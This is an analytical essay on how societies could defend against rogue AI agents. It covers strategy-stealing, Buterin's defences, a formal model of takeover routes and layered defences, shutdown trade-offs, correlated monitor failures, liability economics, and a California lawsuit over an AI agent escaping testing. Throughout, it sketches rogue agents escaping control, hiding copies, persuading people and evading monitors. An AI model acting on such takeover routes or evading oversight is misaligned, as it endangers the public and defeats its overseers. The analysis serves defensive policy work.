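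Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, disagrees about the pace of AI progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier* says that AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. The internet takeover Amodei has warned of would be a disaster, but the rogue agents would still have to turn control over computers into control over people.

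The Hugging Face attack is a problem for LeCun's argument even if better sandboxes would have prevented it, because the bad AI wasn't less advanced than the good AI. Faster progress can't keep good AI ahead of bad AI if the newest systems are the ones that go rogue.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a more careful argument in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark never hurts the player who has it. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy too. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

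Christiano assumes that humans with aligned AI can copy a rogue AI in a similar way. Suppose a rogue agent controls 1% of the world's resources, such as computers, factories and money, and humans control the rest. Humans could divide their share into 99 equal parts and assign each part an aligned AI as capable as the agent. Each aligned AI can use whatever strategy works best for the agent, so none should do worse than the agent on average. If the 99 aligned AIs and the agent all do equally well on average, humans end up with about 99% of the influence over the future.

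This argument doesn't need a frontier lead at all, because equal ability and greater numbers are enough. It treats the contest as something like total effort, with everyone's resources adding up:

$$\text{human share} = \frac{eR_h}{eR_h + R_a}$$

Here $R_h$ and $R_a$ are the resources of the humans and the agent, and $e$ is how effectively the humans use each unit compared with the agent. Humans keep 99% if $e$ is 1, and still keep about 98% if they are half as effective as the agent.

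A handicap that slows growth is much more serious than a one-off handicap. Suppose the agent starts with 1% of the humans' resources, and the humans' resources grow by 20% a year. The agent catches up in about 16 years if its resources grow by 60% a year, and in about 57 years if they grow by 30%. The argument therefore depends on whether the humans' disadvantages are one-off or keep compounding.

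People have some disadvantages because they want things besides power. They spend money on holidays and hospitals, while an agent might invest everything it has. Christiano thinks that caring less about the long term could cause humans a one-time loss without changing the basic dynamics. This seems plausible if people can invest enough once they recognise the threat, but less so if the agent stays hidden and they don't know they are in a contest.

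People also want AI that they can understand and correct, and some of the agent's best strategies may be too complicated for anyone to check. Christiano answers that the aligned AI can gather flexible influence, which people can later use however they choose. This spares them from explaining all their values in advance, but they still have to trust an AI whose plans they may not understand. If they insist on approving each of its moves, and each approval takes half an hour, an agent that acts once a minute can make 30 moves for each one they approve.

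The agent may also have strategies that humans wouldn't want to copy, such as poisoning the air, which it doesn't breathe. Christiano suggested that in the worst case aligned AI could store people's minds on computers until the conflict was over. Nobody can do that today, and many people would regard it as a defeat.

The weakest-link problem returns if 1% of the world's resources is enough to build a weapon that kills everyone, because the other 99% then helps only if it can stop the weapon. Strategy-stealing is therefore a good defence against an agent that tries to outgrow humanity, but a much weaker one against an agent that can win with a single attack.

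### Defences from the second-best AI

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, describes such an attack. In its darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly in mid-2030. They infect almost everyone, and a chemical spray then makes the infections deadly.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argues that if the leading AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, as it does in the scenario, an only slightly weaker AI should be able to put sensors, air filters and germ-killing lamps into buildings by then.

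Buterin estimates that better air could cut the spread of a disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3, and stronger immune systems by 1.5. These multiply to a factor of 18. Each case of measles, which infects about 15 others in an unprotected population, would then infect fewer than one.

These numbers assume that everybody has the protection. In the earlier formula for vaccines, a factor of 18 corresponds to an effectiveness of about 94%. With 90% coverage, each measles case would still infect 2.25 people on average, and stopping the spread would take about 99% coverage. For a disease with an $R_0$ of 5, about 85% would be enough. A second-best AI may be able to design and build the equipment, but somebody still has to get it into nearly every building.

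Buterin names three conditions for success. Local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control must run physical security. The leading AI must be unable to hack all their defences at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. The second condition makes the biological defence depend on computer security, because an agent that could hack and switch off every sensor and warning would remove much of the protection against a disease.

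Buterin is optimistic about defending against hacking in the long run. Once strong bug-finding AI is available to everyone, developers can find the flaws in their software before releasing it. Some software will stay flawed, but Buterin thinks people can secure the systems that keep them alive. This is more plausible for new systems than for the old, unpatched ones in many hospitals.

To defend against persuasion, Buterin would give each person an AI that works only for them. A manipulative AI would then have to persuade a person advised by an AI slightly weaker than itself. The politicians, officials and programmers who make the important decisions could get advisers first. Protecting them is a much smaller task than protecting the whole public, but an agent could still recruit people without advisers to work in a laboratory.

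These defences can be useful without winning outright. An AI that already has a powerful position may not attack if the attack would probably fail in part. Suppose its position is worth 60 to it, a takeover is worth 100, and failure leaves it with nothing. It attacks only if its chance of success is above 60%. A hidden agent whose position is worth 1 would attack at any chance above 1%. A model that expects its developer to replace it within months may also have little to lose. Imperfect defences may not deter AIs with little to lose, but they could still defeat one, and its failure would warn everyone else.

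Buterin's defences make a sudden, clean AI victory much less likely, but humans could still lose a long war against a stronger industrial power. By the end of *AI 2027*, the leading AI commands the industry of both the United States and China. France, for example, might keep its electricity running through a cyberattack and still lose to an army of robots.

### The single domain theorem

According to a pessimistic argument known as the *single domain theorem*, an agent that could attack in many domains, such as hacking or biology, needs to beat the defenders in only one, provided that winning there is enough for a takeover.

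The earlier formula for routes and layers assumed that the agent was equally good at everything. To test the theorem, give it an ability $a_d$ in each domain $d$. If layer $\ell$ has strength $s_\ell$ and belongs to domain $d(\ell)$, the defenders' margin is

$$M = \min_{\text{routes } r}\ \max_{\text{layers } \ell \text{ on } r}\left(s_\ell - a_{d(\ell)}\right).$$

The defence holds if $M$ is positive. If a domain is sufficient for a takeover, some route has all its layers in that domain. An agent that beats all those layers makes $M$ negative, however well the defenders do elsewhere. The theorem is therefore true by definition, because a "sufficient" domain is one where the agent needs nothing else. The substantive disagreement is over whether any domain is sufficient.

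For example, suppose an agent has abilities of 10 in hacking, 5 in persuasion and 4 in biology, and the defences in those domains have strengths of 6, 7 and 8. The agent beats the hacking defence by 4. But if one route to a takeover requires hacking and persuasion, and the other requires hacking and biology, the defence holds on both, with margins of 2 in persuasion and 4 in biology. If there is also a third route that needs only hacking, perhaps because an army has put its weapons under the control of networked software, the margin on that route is −4 and the defence fails.

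The army could fix this by raising its computer security from 6 to more than 10. It could also require a person to approve each use of the weapons in a way that no software can bypass. The agent would then have to persuade somebody as well, and the margin would return to 2 without any improvement in security. Whether a domain is sufficient depends on how people arrange their institutions, and a society that hands more of its factories and weapons to networked AI may make hacking sufficient where it wasn't before.

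Even a takeover route that looks short can cross several domains. An agent might escape from its training computers, persuade someone to copy it onto a computer that controls a weapon of mass destruction, fire the weapon once, and threaten to fire it again unless people obeyed. Monitoring could catch the escape, the person could refuse to copy the agent, and a two-person rule could stop the launch. An agent that designed a pathogen would still have to get past DNA screening and laboratory safeguards.

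Suppose a takeover requires ten steps, and defenders have an even chance of stopping each one. A single attempt then succeeds about once in 1,000 times. But an agent that made 700 independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Requiring many steps therefore protects people well only if a failed attempt leaves the agent worse off, for example because defenders trace the agent and close the route it used.

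Strength in one domain can also make up for weakness in another. An agent that hacks bank accounts can pay people to do its laboratory work, and one that is persuasive enough might talk people into doing everything else. This is probably the best argument that strength in one domain could be enough. But each substitution takes steps that defenders can interrupt. Banks can freeze accounts, and the people the agent hires can go to the police.

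The agent's freedom to choose its weapon also weakens arguments that cover only one weapon. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* considers nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small machines. If defending against nanotechnology turned out to be easier than attacking with it, a hostile superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) would choose another weapon. Showing that biological weapons would fail is useful, but it doesn't establish protection against a takeover until someone has shown the same for the other routes.

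### Permission and trust

A stronger AI can also fail because people won't let it act. An AI-generated abstract of Byrnes's *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) gives several reasons why good AGIs might not stop bad ones. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) Attack may be easier than defence, the defenders may lack resources, and people may not trust the good AGIs enough to use them. Some bad AGIs may also be so dangerous that defenders have to prevent anyone from building them.

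The law constrains aligned AI more than rogue AI. A rogue agent can break into servers, hire people with stolen money and ignore borders, while an aligned AI has human operators who are liable for what it does. An aligned AI can remove an intruder from a computer if the owner agrees. Otherwise, perhaps only the police could lawfully use the AI this way, and only in their own country. If an agent gained power by entirely legal means, such as running profitable companies, defenders might have no legal grounds to stop it.

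Delays could matter as much as outright bans. If copies of an agent double every five days and a court order takes ten days, the number of copies quadruples before the hunters are allowed to start, however capable their AI is.

The law also gives defenders advantages. They can raise money openly, use public broadcasts, and get help from the police, cloud companies and other governments. An agent in hiding has to deceive or pay its helpers, and may lose them once they learn who they are working for. The value of these advantages depends on who operates the defending AI. A private security company needs its customers' consent, whereas an army has more force but faces tighter limits at home.

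Governments could approve emergency powers in advance. A police AI might have standing permission to isolate an infected computer for 48 hours, with a judge reviewing each case afterwards. This would remove much of the delay, but a misaligned police AI, or a government that wanted to suppress its opponents, could use the same power against anyone's computer and do a lot of damage in 48 hours.

Byrnes's abstract describes more extreme remedies. People could forcibly prevent the creation of any AGI, build a huge defence system after an AGI had caused a catastrophe, or rely on friendly AGIs that humans cannot correct or switch off. Byrnes considers all of them unlikely to happen. Relying on friendly AGIs would solve the problem of slow human approval, but people would then depend permanently on having built them correctly.

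### A scenario exercise that ended in defeat

A scenario exercise in Washington, D.C., based on *AI 2027*, shows how shutting down AI, a sensible precaution, might help a rogue agent. The players included well-known AI thinkers and current and former officials. After an AI openly went rogue, giving them a very clear warning, they took a few months to shut AI down internationally by unplugging the servers. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers, and most of the players agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone and rebuild its power.

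The players' shutdown reduced $H$, the strength of the best defender, to roughly that of unaided humans. The agent's ability, $a$, stayed the same because it had found a refuge. Before the shutdown, other AIs might have been able to find the agent or compete with it.

We can't tell from the exercise how likely this outcome is, because it was a game with invented facts and the result depended largely on what the players thought a superintelligence could do. A slower or less capable agent might have run out of computing power while it hid. But the players faced a real choice, and we can say what it depends on.

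Let $u$ be the chance that a shutdown catches every copy. If it doesn't, humans without AI win with probability $w_0$. If people keep their defending AI running, they win with probability $w_1$, unless that AI is rogue too, which has probability $z$ and means defeat. A shutdown is better if

$$u + (1-u)w_0 > (1-z)w_1.$$

If $u$ is 0.3, $w_0$ is 0.1 and $w_1$ is 0.8, the shutdown succeeds with probability 0.37. If the chance $z$ that the defenders are rogue is 10%, keeping them running succeeds with probability 0.72, and the shutdown becomes the better choice only when $z$ exceeds about 54%. A faster shutdown would raise $u$ and make the players' decision easier to defend. Estimating $z$ is the hard part, because one AI going rogue is evidence that others with similar training might do so too.

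### When the defences share a flaw

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine how often safety techniques would fail together. If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion. If they always fail at the same time, that chance is still 10%, which is worse than using one technique with a 1% chance of failing.

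Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. Suppose a shared flaw brings down all $k$ layers with probability $c$, and otherwise each fails independently with probability $f$. The chance that they all fail is

$$P = c + (1-c)f^k.$$

If $c$ is 0.01 and $f$ is 0.1, two layers fail together about 2% of the time, and ten layers fail together about 1% of the time. Adding layers can't reduce the risk below 1%, so after the first few, looking for the shared flaw is more useful than adding another layer.

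Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail. The conditions include sudden jumps in ability, AIs that pretend to be aligned during training, AIs that collude with each other, and a high *safety tax*, which means that the technique makes a system so costly or weak that developers may not use it.

The cheap techniques share most of their weaknesses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is vulnerable to five of the seven conditions. Two related techniques, one using ratings from another AI and the other using a weaker supervisor, are vulnerable to the same five conditions and to collusion, according to Dung and Mai's table. Adding them to human feedback would therefore not rule out any of its five weaknesses.

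*Debate* and *representation engineering* look like a much better pair. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and changes the internal patterns behind a model's behaviour. In the table, only one condition clearly defeats both, in which a model learns to behave well in training but applies what it learned dangerously in new situations. Dung and Mai don't know whether the two methods can work together in practice, and they call their whole analysis exploratory. Counting shared conditions also doesn't show how probable each one is.

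They were studying ways to make one AI safe, but the same problem could affect AIs that guard against a rogue agent. If the agent and its guards come from the same model, whatever made the agent rogue might also make the guards ignore or help it. A trick that deceives one guard may also deceive the others. If an organisation uses the best model for monitoring, code review and approving payments, a flaw in that model could defeat all three layers of defence.

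This creates a trade-off between strength and independence. Suppose a company can add a guard of strength 10 that shares its existing guard's training, or one of strength 8 from another developer. If the rogue agent's ability is 7, either is strong enough, and the independent one is probably better. If the agent's ability is 9, only the first could stop it. The choice is easier when several developers have a frontier lead, since defenders can then use strong systems that are less likely to fail together. Offline backups and physical locks can add layers that don't depend on any AI.

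Buterin also worries about one AI getting far ahead of the others, because nobody could resist it if it became misaligned. He wants capable AI to spread widely enough to keep a balance of power, but he doesn't want frontier development to go faster. He prefers defences that protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") to ones that hunt down attackers, because a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it to attack.

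"Lead" can mean the best AI's advantage over rogue agents or over the other defenders. Suppose the best AI under human direction has ability 8, the second-best has 6, and the strongest rogue agent has 5. The best AI leads the rogue agent by 3, but if it goes rogue, the remaining defenders are 2 behind it. If only the best AI's ability rises, to 13, its lead over the rogue agent grows to 8, and the defenders' shortfall if it goes rogue grows to 7. A larger lead therefore makes people safer from other agents but puts them in more danger if the leader goes rogue. It is worth having only if people have strong reasons to believe the leader is aligned.

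### Evidence that would change minds

A useful experiment would add AI defenders to a test like Zero Energy, where GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the simulated network in every run but faced no active defenders. The testers could keep the attacker the same and gradually strengthen the defenders. If somewhat stronger defenders stopped nearly every attack, this would support LeCun's expectation that smarter AI would win. If the attacks kept succeeding, the pessimists would have a stronger case, at least for hacking.

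Hacking tests alone can't settle whether one domain is enough for a takeover. Testers could also give an agent complete control of a simulated country's computer networks and see how far it gets against people playing the police, the army and the electricity companies. Optimists would have reason to worry if the agent regularly won without anyone's help, while pessimists could be more hopeful if it kept failing at the same physical or human steps, even after many attempts to learn from its mistakes. Neither result would apply directly to a superintelligence, which might find routes the designers hadn't imagined.

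Developers can already measure whether monitors fail together. If two monitors each miss 10% of the attacks in a test and their failures are independent, about 1% of attacks should get past both. If 8% get past both, the second monitor adds little, even if it comes from another company. Testers would need to include agents that try to deceive or recruit the monitors, because monitors that make independent mistakes on ordinary attacks may still share a weakness that such an agent could exploit.

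Whether strategy-stealing would work depends more on the people overseeing a defending AI than on how capable the AI is. The case for it would be stronger if governments could give the AI permission to act within hours during a drill, and if its operators could check its plans without slowing it down much. A drill would support the sceptics if the strongest AI found the rogue agent on the first day but then waited two weeks for permission to remove it, however large its lead in capability.

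## Who pays for the missing protection, and how the structure can be changed

A company that repairs an old server pays the whole cost, but much of the benefit may go to other organisations that a rogue agent could have attacked from that server. The company therefore has less reason to make the repair than all those organisations would have together. How far protection falls short, and whose effort would make up the shortfall, depends on how the defenders' efforts combine.

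### What each defender chooses to do

In Varian's model, two defenders each decide how much effort to make. Defender $i$ pays $c_i$ per unit of effort $x_i$ and gains $v_i$ if the system works, which happens with probability $P(F)$. The defender maximises

$$v_iP(F) - c_ix_i,$$

while the best outcome for the two together maximises

$$(v_1+v_2)P(F) - c_1x_1 - c_2x_2.$$

Suppose a software company and a clinic share a system. The company gains 50 if the system works, the clinic gains 5, and each pays 1 per unit of effort. Let $P(F) = 1 - e^{-F}$ be the probability that the system works with protection $F$, so each extra unit of protection helps less than the one before. A defender acting alone, with gain $v_i$ and unit cost $c_i$, would stop at $F = \ln(v_i/c_i)$, where the marginal benefit of effort equals its marginal cost. This is 3.91 for the company and 1.61 for the clinic.

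Under total effort, the company supplies 3.91 and the clinic supplies nothing, because the total is already more than the clinic would supply on its own. The system then works with probability 0.98. In general, the defender with the higher ratio of benefit to cost supplies all the effort and the other *free rides*, meaning that it benefits without contributing. The defender that supplies the effort may be the one with the higher cost per unit. If the clinic could supply effort at 0.5 per unit, the company would still supply all of it, at twice the cost.

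Free riding does more damage when many people share the benefit. If 100 clinics each gain 5 and there is no company, total effort stays at 1.61, the same as one clinic would make alone, and the system works with probability 0.8. The clinics would be best off with a total of 6.21, which would raise the probability to 0.998.

Under the weakest-link rule, neither defender gains by doing more than the other. The clinic stops at 1.61, so the company does too, and the system again works with probability 0.8. Any lower level that they both choose is also an equilibrium, even zero, because neither can make the system more reliable alone. Varian expects them to settle on 1.61, the highest equilibrium, because both prefer it. The best level for the two together is 3.31, which would raise the probability to 0.96.

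Adding defenders with different costs makes a weakest-link defence worse. If every defender gains $v$ and the least efficient one pays $c_{\max}$ per unit, the system in this example works with probability

$$P = 1 - \frac{c_{\max}}{v}.$$

If three organisations each gain 50 and pay 1, 2 and 5 per unit of effort, the level of protection under weakest-link defence is 0.9. Adding a fourth that pays 25, perhaps because its software is very old, lowers it to 0.5. Under total effort, the fourth organisation would change nothing, because the one with the lowest cost would still provide all the effort.

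Varian finds that a weakest-link group of identical defenders can reach the best level of protection without outside help, however many members it has. The problem arises when some members have higher costs or less to lose than others. A group of similar banks may therefore need much less intervention than a supply chain that includes both banks and small contractors.

The best-shot case is not quite equivalent to total effort, although Varian treats it that way, because it can have a second equilibrium. Suppose two defenders each face a cost of 1 per unit of effort, and gain 10 and 8 respectively if the system works. Under total effort, the first defender always does the work. Under best-shot, there is also an equilibrium in which the second defender supplies 2.08 and the system works with probability 0.875. The first defender then gets 8.75 by doing nothing. Its own effort would count only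 if it exceeded 2.08, and replacing the other's work would leave it with only 6.70. So when two companies are about equally good at hunting rogue agents, either might end up doing the work, and each has a reason to wait for the other.

### Who contributes in experiments

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested these ideas on people. Theory predicts the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best-shot. When participants contributed in turn, the results strongly confirmed the theory for all three rules tested. When they submitted sealed bids at the same time, which was harder, they still made some progress towards the theoretical ideal.

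Taking turns should help in a weakest-link defence. If the company moves first, it knows that the clinic will match it up to 1.61, so the two avoid all the lower equilibria. Large organisations may therefore have a reason to publish the dates by which they will replace old cryptography, since their partners can then match them without fear of wasted effort.

Under total effort, having one defender go first can make the system less reliable, because that defender can commit to doing nothing. In the example with gains of 10 and 8, the first defender would rather leave the work to the second, which lowers the probability that the system works from 0.9 to 0.875. Outside the laboratory, defenders also have trouble seeing what others have done, and a supplier can announce that it has secured its network when it hasn't.

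### Fines, strict liability and due care

The law can change these choices by making defenders pay for failures. Under total effort, Varian would fine the defender with the lowest cost of effort whenever the system fails, by an amount equal to the other's loss. If that is defender 1, it maximises

$$v_1P(F) - v_2[1-P(F)] - c_1x_1,$$

and stops when $(v_1+v_2)P'(F) = c_1$, which is exactly the condition for the best outcome. (The printed paper has a plus sign before the fine, which would turn it into a reward for failure. The conclusion is correct once the sign is changed.)

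Lawyers and economists call this defender the *least-cost avoider*. The idea works well when one party's effort can replace another's, which isn't possible in a weakest-link defence. Fining the company would therefore achieve nothing while the clinic stayed at 1.61.

*Strict liability* makes a party pay the victim's losses no matter how careful it was. Suppose the company must pay the clinic 5 whenever their shared system fails. The clinic then has 5 whether the system works or not, so it saves money by making no effort. Under total effort this would be harmless, because the company should be doing the work anyway. Under the weakest-link rule, the clinic's lack of effort reduces protection to zero, and the system is certain to fail.

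Varian therefore recommends a *negligence* rule for weakest-link tasks. A court sets a standard of due care, here 3.31, and a party that falls short pays the other's losses if the system fails. If the company meets the standard, the clinic's best choice is to meet it too. The clinic then expects to net 1.50, whereas if it stayed at 1.61 it would have a one-in-five chance of owing the company 50. Other equilibria can remain, but a published standard gives everyone the same level to aim for.

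The clinic is still worse off than it was without the law, when it expected 2.39. The company gains about 6.5, so it could pay the clinic 1 to meet the standard and leave both better off. A due-care rule and a subsidy can produce the same protection, but the weakest party pays much of the cost under the rule, while whoever benefits most pays for the subsidy. A clinic may also be unable to pay a debt of 50, in which case the threat of liability would influence it less.

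If several companies benefit from the clinic's security, each would prefer that another pay the subsidy. Funding the weakest link is then a total-effort task with its own free riders, which is one argument for funding it through taxes or a compulsory industry levy.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

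Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to safeguards OpenAI has strengthened since July. Smalley (2026) adds in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state seeks penalties of \$2,500 per violation and the return of money that people lost. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, 80 of them would cost a defendant only \$200,000. It might instead count violations by, for example, the number of people OpenAI misled, but the order to change its practices could well matter more than the penalties.

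California relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, so the case won't directly test Varian's comparison. Florida's June 2026 suit includes claims of both negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), but it concerns harm to ChatGPT's users. California's allegations still resemble a due-care case because they focus on what OpenAI knew, which safeguards it left out and whether it followed its own policies. A court order specifying better safeguards would in effect set a standard for OpenAI, and other developers might adopt it to avoid being sued.

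The California Attorney General's Office also argues that the public shouldn't have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. The formulas for routes and layers partly support this. An agent in a test must get out of the developer's environment and then into another network, so either layer can stop it. The developer is probably the least-cost avoider, since securing one test environment is much cheaper than securing every network on the internet.

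But targets can't rely on developers for all their protection. Some rogue agents may run on stolen computers or in countries where no American court can reach whoever built them. Full compensation could also give targets less reason to protect themselves. California's penalties would avoid this problem, because they punish the developer without paying the target.

Strict liability might work better between developers. Each would pay for the damage its own agents do, and none would need the others to match its effort. This assumes that investigators can trace an agent to its developer and that the developer can afford to pay for the damage. Once a potential loss exceeds a company's total assets, liability gives the company little extra reason to prevent a larger one.

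### Voluntary practices for developers

A due-care standard needs somebody to say what careful developers do. In October 2026, three US agencies published a possible starting point: the standards agency NIST, the NSA and CISA, which helps to protect civilian networks and infrastructure. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten practices, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. ("Super intelligence" is the agencies' term for the AI systems concerned, including those in use today.)

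The document defines an incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that get around the operator's controls. An action counts as instructed if an outsider tricked the agent into taking it. Besides hacking, an unauthorised payment or an unapproved message to a stranger can qualify.

Much of the advice assumes that agents will look for weaknesses and find them. Developers should give an agent only the access its task needs, restrict it to an approved list of network addresses, and discard each machine after one task. They should focus especially on ways an agent could copy its weights or run a model unobserved. They should also build a fast way to stop agents and practise using it.

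*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes the agencies' guidance as the federal government's most detailed on securing the environments where developers test AI. But the guidance is voluntary. Careful developers may already follow most of it, while the least careful one can ignore it, and containment fails if any one developer lets an agent out. The recommended practices could still have indirect legal force if courts use them to decide whether a developer took reasonable care.

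Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. This is a fair criticism of the guidance's scope. NIST, NSA and CISA do tell developers to coordinate with affected parties and to provide a channel for outside reports, which might have helped Hugging Face reach the right people at OpenAI sooner. But the advice is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. A hospital that finds an unfamiliar agent in its network needs to know how to remove it, who can identify its owner, and who will pay for the repairs.

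*CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that CISA issued defensive guidance in December, as government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure faced more AI-driven attacks. Targets can read the guidance for free, but containing intruders faster takes staff or tools that the weakest organisations often lack.

### Raising the minimum

Liability works after something has gone wrong. Governments can also require a minimum level of protection in advance, for example by making anyone who connects to a hospital network install urgent security patches within a fixed time. This directly raises the lowest $x_i$, on which a weakest-link defence depends.

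The cost falls mostly on organisations for which security is expensive. In the earlier example, a clinic that pays 2 per unit of effort would have to spend 6.63 to reach an effort of 3.31, for a benefit of less than 5. It would do better to leave the system or close. That would remove a weak target, but its patients would need another clinic. The government also has to inspect thousands of organisations and keep raising the minimum as agents improve. Only about a third of UK businesses have even a two-week patching policy, so a strict rule might lead to a lot of paperwork and exemptions before it improved security much.

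### Letting stronger defenders do the work

A strong defender can instead do the weakest defenders' work for them. A hosting company can run a clinic's servers, and a software maker can install fixes automatically. The protection of many small organisations then depends on the skill of one large one, so a frontier lead can help even organisations with no security staff.

This makes customers dependent on the provider. Suppose each of 1,000 clinics has a 5% chance of a break-in this year if it runs its own servers, and a hosting company has a 1% chance of a break-in that reaches all its customers. The results below assume that break-ins are independent.

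| Who runs the servers | Chance that no clinic suffers a break-in | Average number of clinics affected | Chance that all are affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each clinic | Practically zero | 50 | Practically zero |
| One hosting company | 99% | 10 | 1% |
| Three companies with a third of the clinics each | 97% | 10 | 1 in a million |

One host is best for keeping an agent from getting any foothold, but it is the worst choice in the table for preventing every clinic from failing at once. Three hosts look like a good compromise, but only if they don't all use the same software or the same AI model to guard it. A provider with no competitors can also raise its prices, and a faulty automatic update can cause as much disruption as an attack.

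### Fewer targets and more layers

An organisation can also remove targets by retiring old servers, closing unused accounts or taking machines off the internet. If each target holds with probability 0.999, cutting their number from 1,000 to 100 raises the chance that they all hold from 0.37 to 0.90. Removing the weakest ones first would help even more. But people lose the services those targets provided. When Australia closed its Medicare statistics portal after the July intrusion, the public lost a source of health data. Closing too many machines can also leave no backup when one of the others fails.

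More layers on a route make each attempt less likely to succeed, but they also slow down honest users. If each of five independent checks wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate requests, together they block nearly 10%. Staff may then look for ways around the checks and create a new route that has none of them.

Layers can also bring back free riding. The strongest layer on a route may be enough to stop an agent, so the people responsible for each layer can hope that another will do it. A developer might neglect its test environment because it expects targets to have good security, while a target relies on developers to contain their agents. Testing each layer with the others switched off would show whether any of them protected the route.

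### Limiting what one breach can do

The remaining option is to accept that some targets will fail and to make each failure less harmful. An organisation can divide its network into compartments, give each program only the access it needs, cap the payments one account can make and keep offline backups. If a breach of target $j$ has probability $b_j$ and causes a loss $\ell_j$ that stays within that target, the expected loss is

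$$\sum_j b_j\ell_j.$$

When defenders are properly separated, each one's effort counts in proportion to the loss it prevents, which makes the defence much more like total effort. If 1,000 offices each have a 1% chance of a breach and share one open network, a breach somewhere is almost certain and exposes all of them. If the offices are properly separated, about ten suffer a breach and the other 990 carry on.

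In May 2026, security agencies in five countries recommended a similar approach for organisations that use AI agents themselves. They advised prioritising "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, *Careful adoption of agentic AI*, 2026, as quoted by the technology blog TinyFish). These precautions do reduce efficiency. Doctors may have to log in separately to see another department's records, and an agent that needs approval for every irreversible step saves them less time.

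This works well for stolen data or damaged files, but it can't reverse the release of a pathogen. It also does little against an agent whose only goal is to get one computer to run on. In these cases, defenders need layers that stop the agent earlier.

### Giving defenders strong models first

Several of these changes would be easier if defenders had access to the best AI. Defenders may be unable to use a strong model even when one exists, as Hugging Face's responders found when commercial models refused to analyse their logs. In 2025, researchers proposed *differential access*, in which developers would give defenders an advantage by controlling who gets which hacking-related abilities. Developers would promote low-risk abilities widely, limit riskier ones to vetted users, and deny the most dangerous ones to almost everybody, while still making some defensive use of them.

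The proposal would give priority to defenders whose work protects others, such as software suppliers and security companies. It would also consider how securely a defender could use a model. This makes sense, because an organisation that can't protect its own network might let an attacker take over the model, which is a powerful hacking tool. But the weakest organisations would then often get access last.

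A government could run a powerful model itself to test the networks of hospitals or water companies, and share only the results with them. They would learn their weaknesses without having to operate or guard the model. They would still have to make the repairs, so the testing should come with money or staff to help. Otherwise the weaknesses may go unrepaired, and a list of them would be very useful to an intruder.

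Somebody also has to decide which organisations to trust. The United States has a process for choosing trusted partners under Executive Order 14409. *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, published by the American science-policy organisation FAS, objects that "trusted partner" status has no established criteria, so nobody can properly assess whether an organisation qualifies. It calls for NIST to publish criteria based on what each organisation does. Clear rules would help a small company that maintains widely used software compete for access with a large one that has better political connections.

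### Countries that can lose access

A defender can also lose access for reasons unrelated to its conduct. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from the rest, so it disabled the models for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning, and their contracts gave them no remedy.

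In the earlier notation, the order removed models from $A_i$, the set that defender $i$ can use. Suppose a country guards its hospitals with a foreign model of strength 10, and the rogue agents it faces have strength 8. If it loses that model and falls back on one of strength 7, its margin drops from 2 to −1, and the frontier lead no longer protects it even though that lead hasn't changed.

Building a national frontier model would avoid this dependence, but few countries can afford it. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run them. They suggest that smaller countries negotiate guaranteed access, pool resources with their neighbours, and keep enough computers within their borders to run models that others have trained. But a guarantee's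 reliability depends on the government that gives it, and shared computers could become another single point of failure.

Open-weight models are the most practical fallback, because nobody can remotely switch off a copy that a country already has. In July 2026, British and American evaluators tested whether one of them, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could attack a simulated corporate network. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, whereas the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. Rogue agents can therefore use the same fallback, and governments may restrict future open-weight models for that reason.

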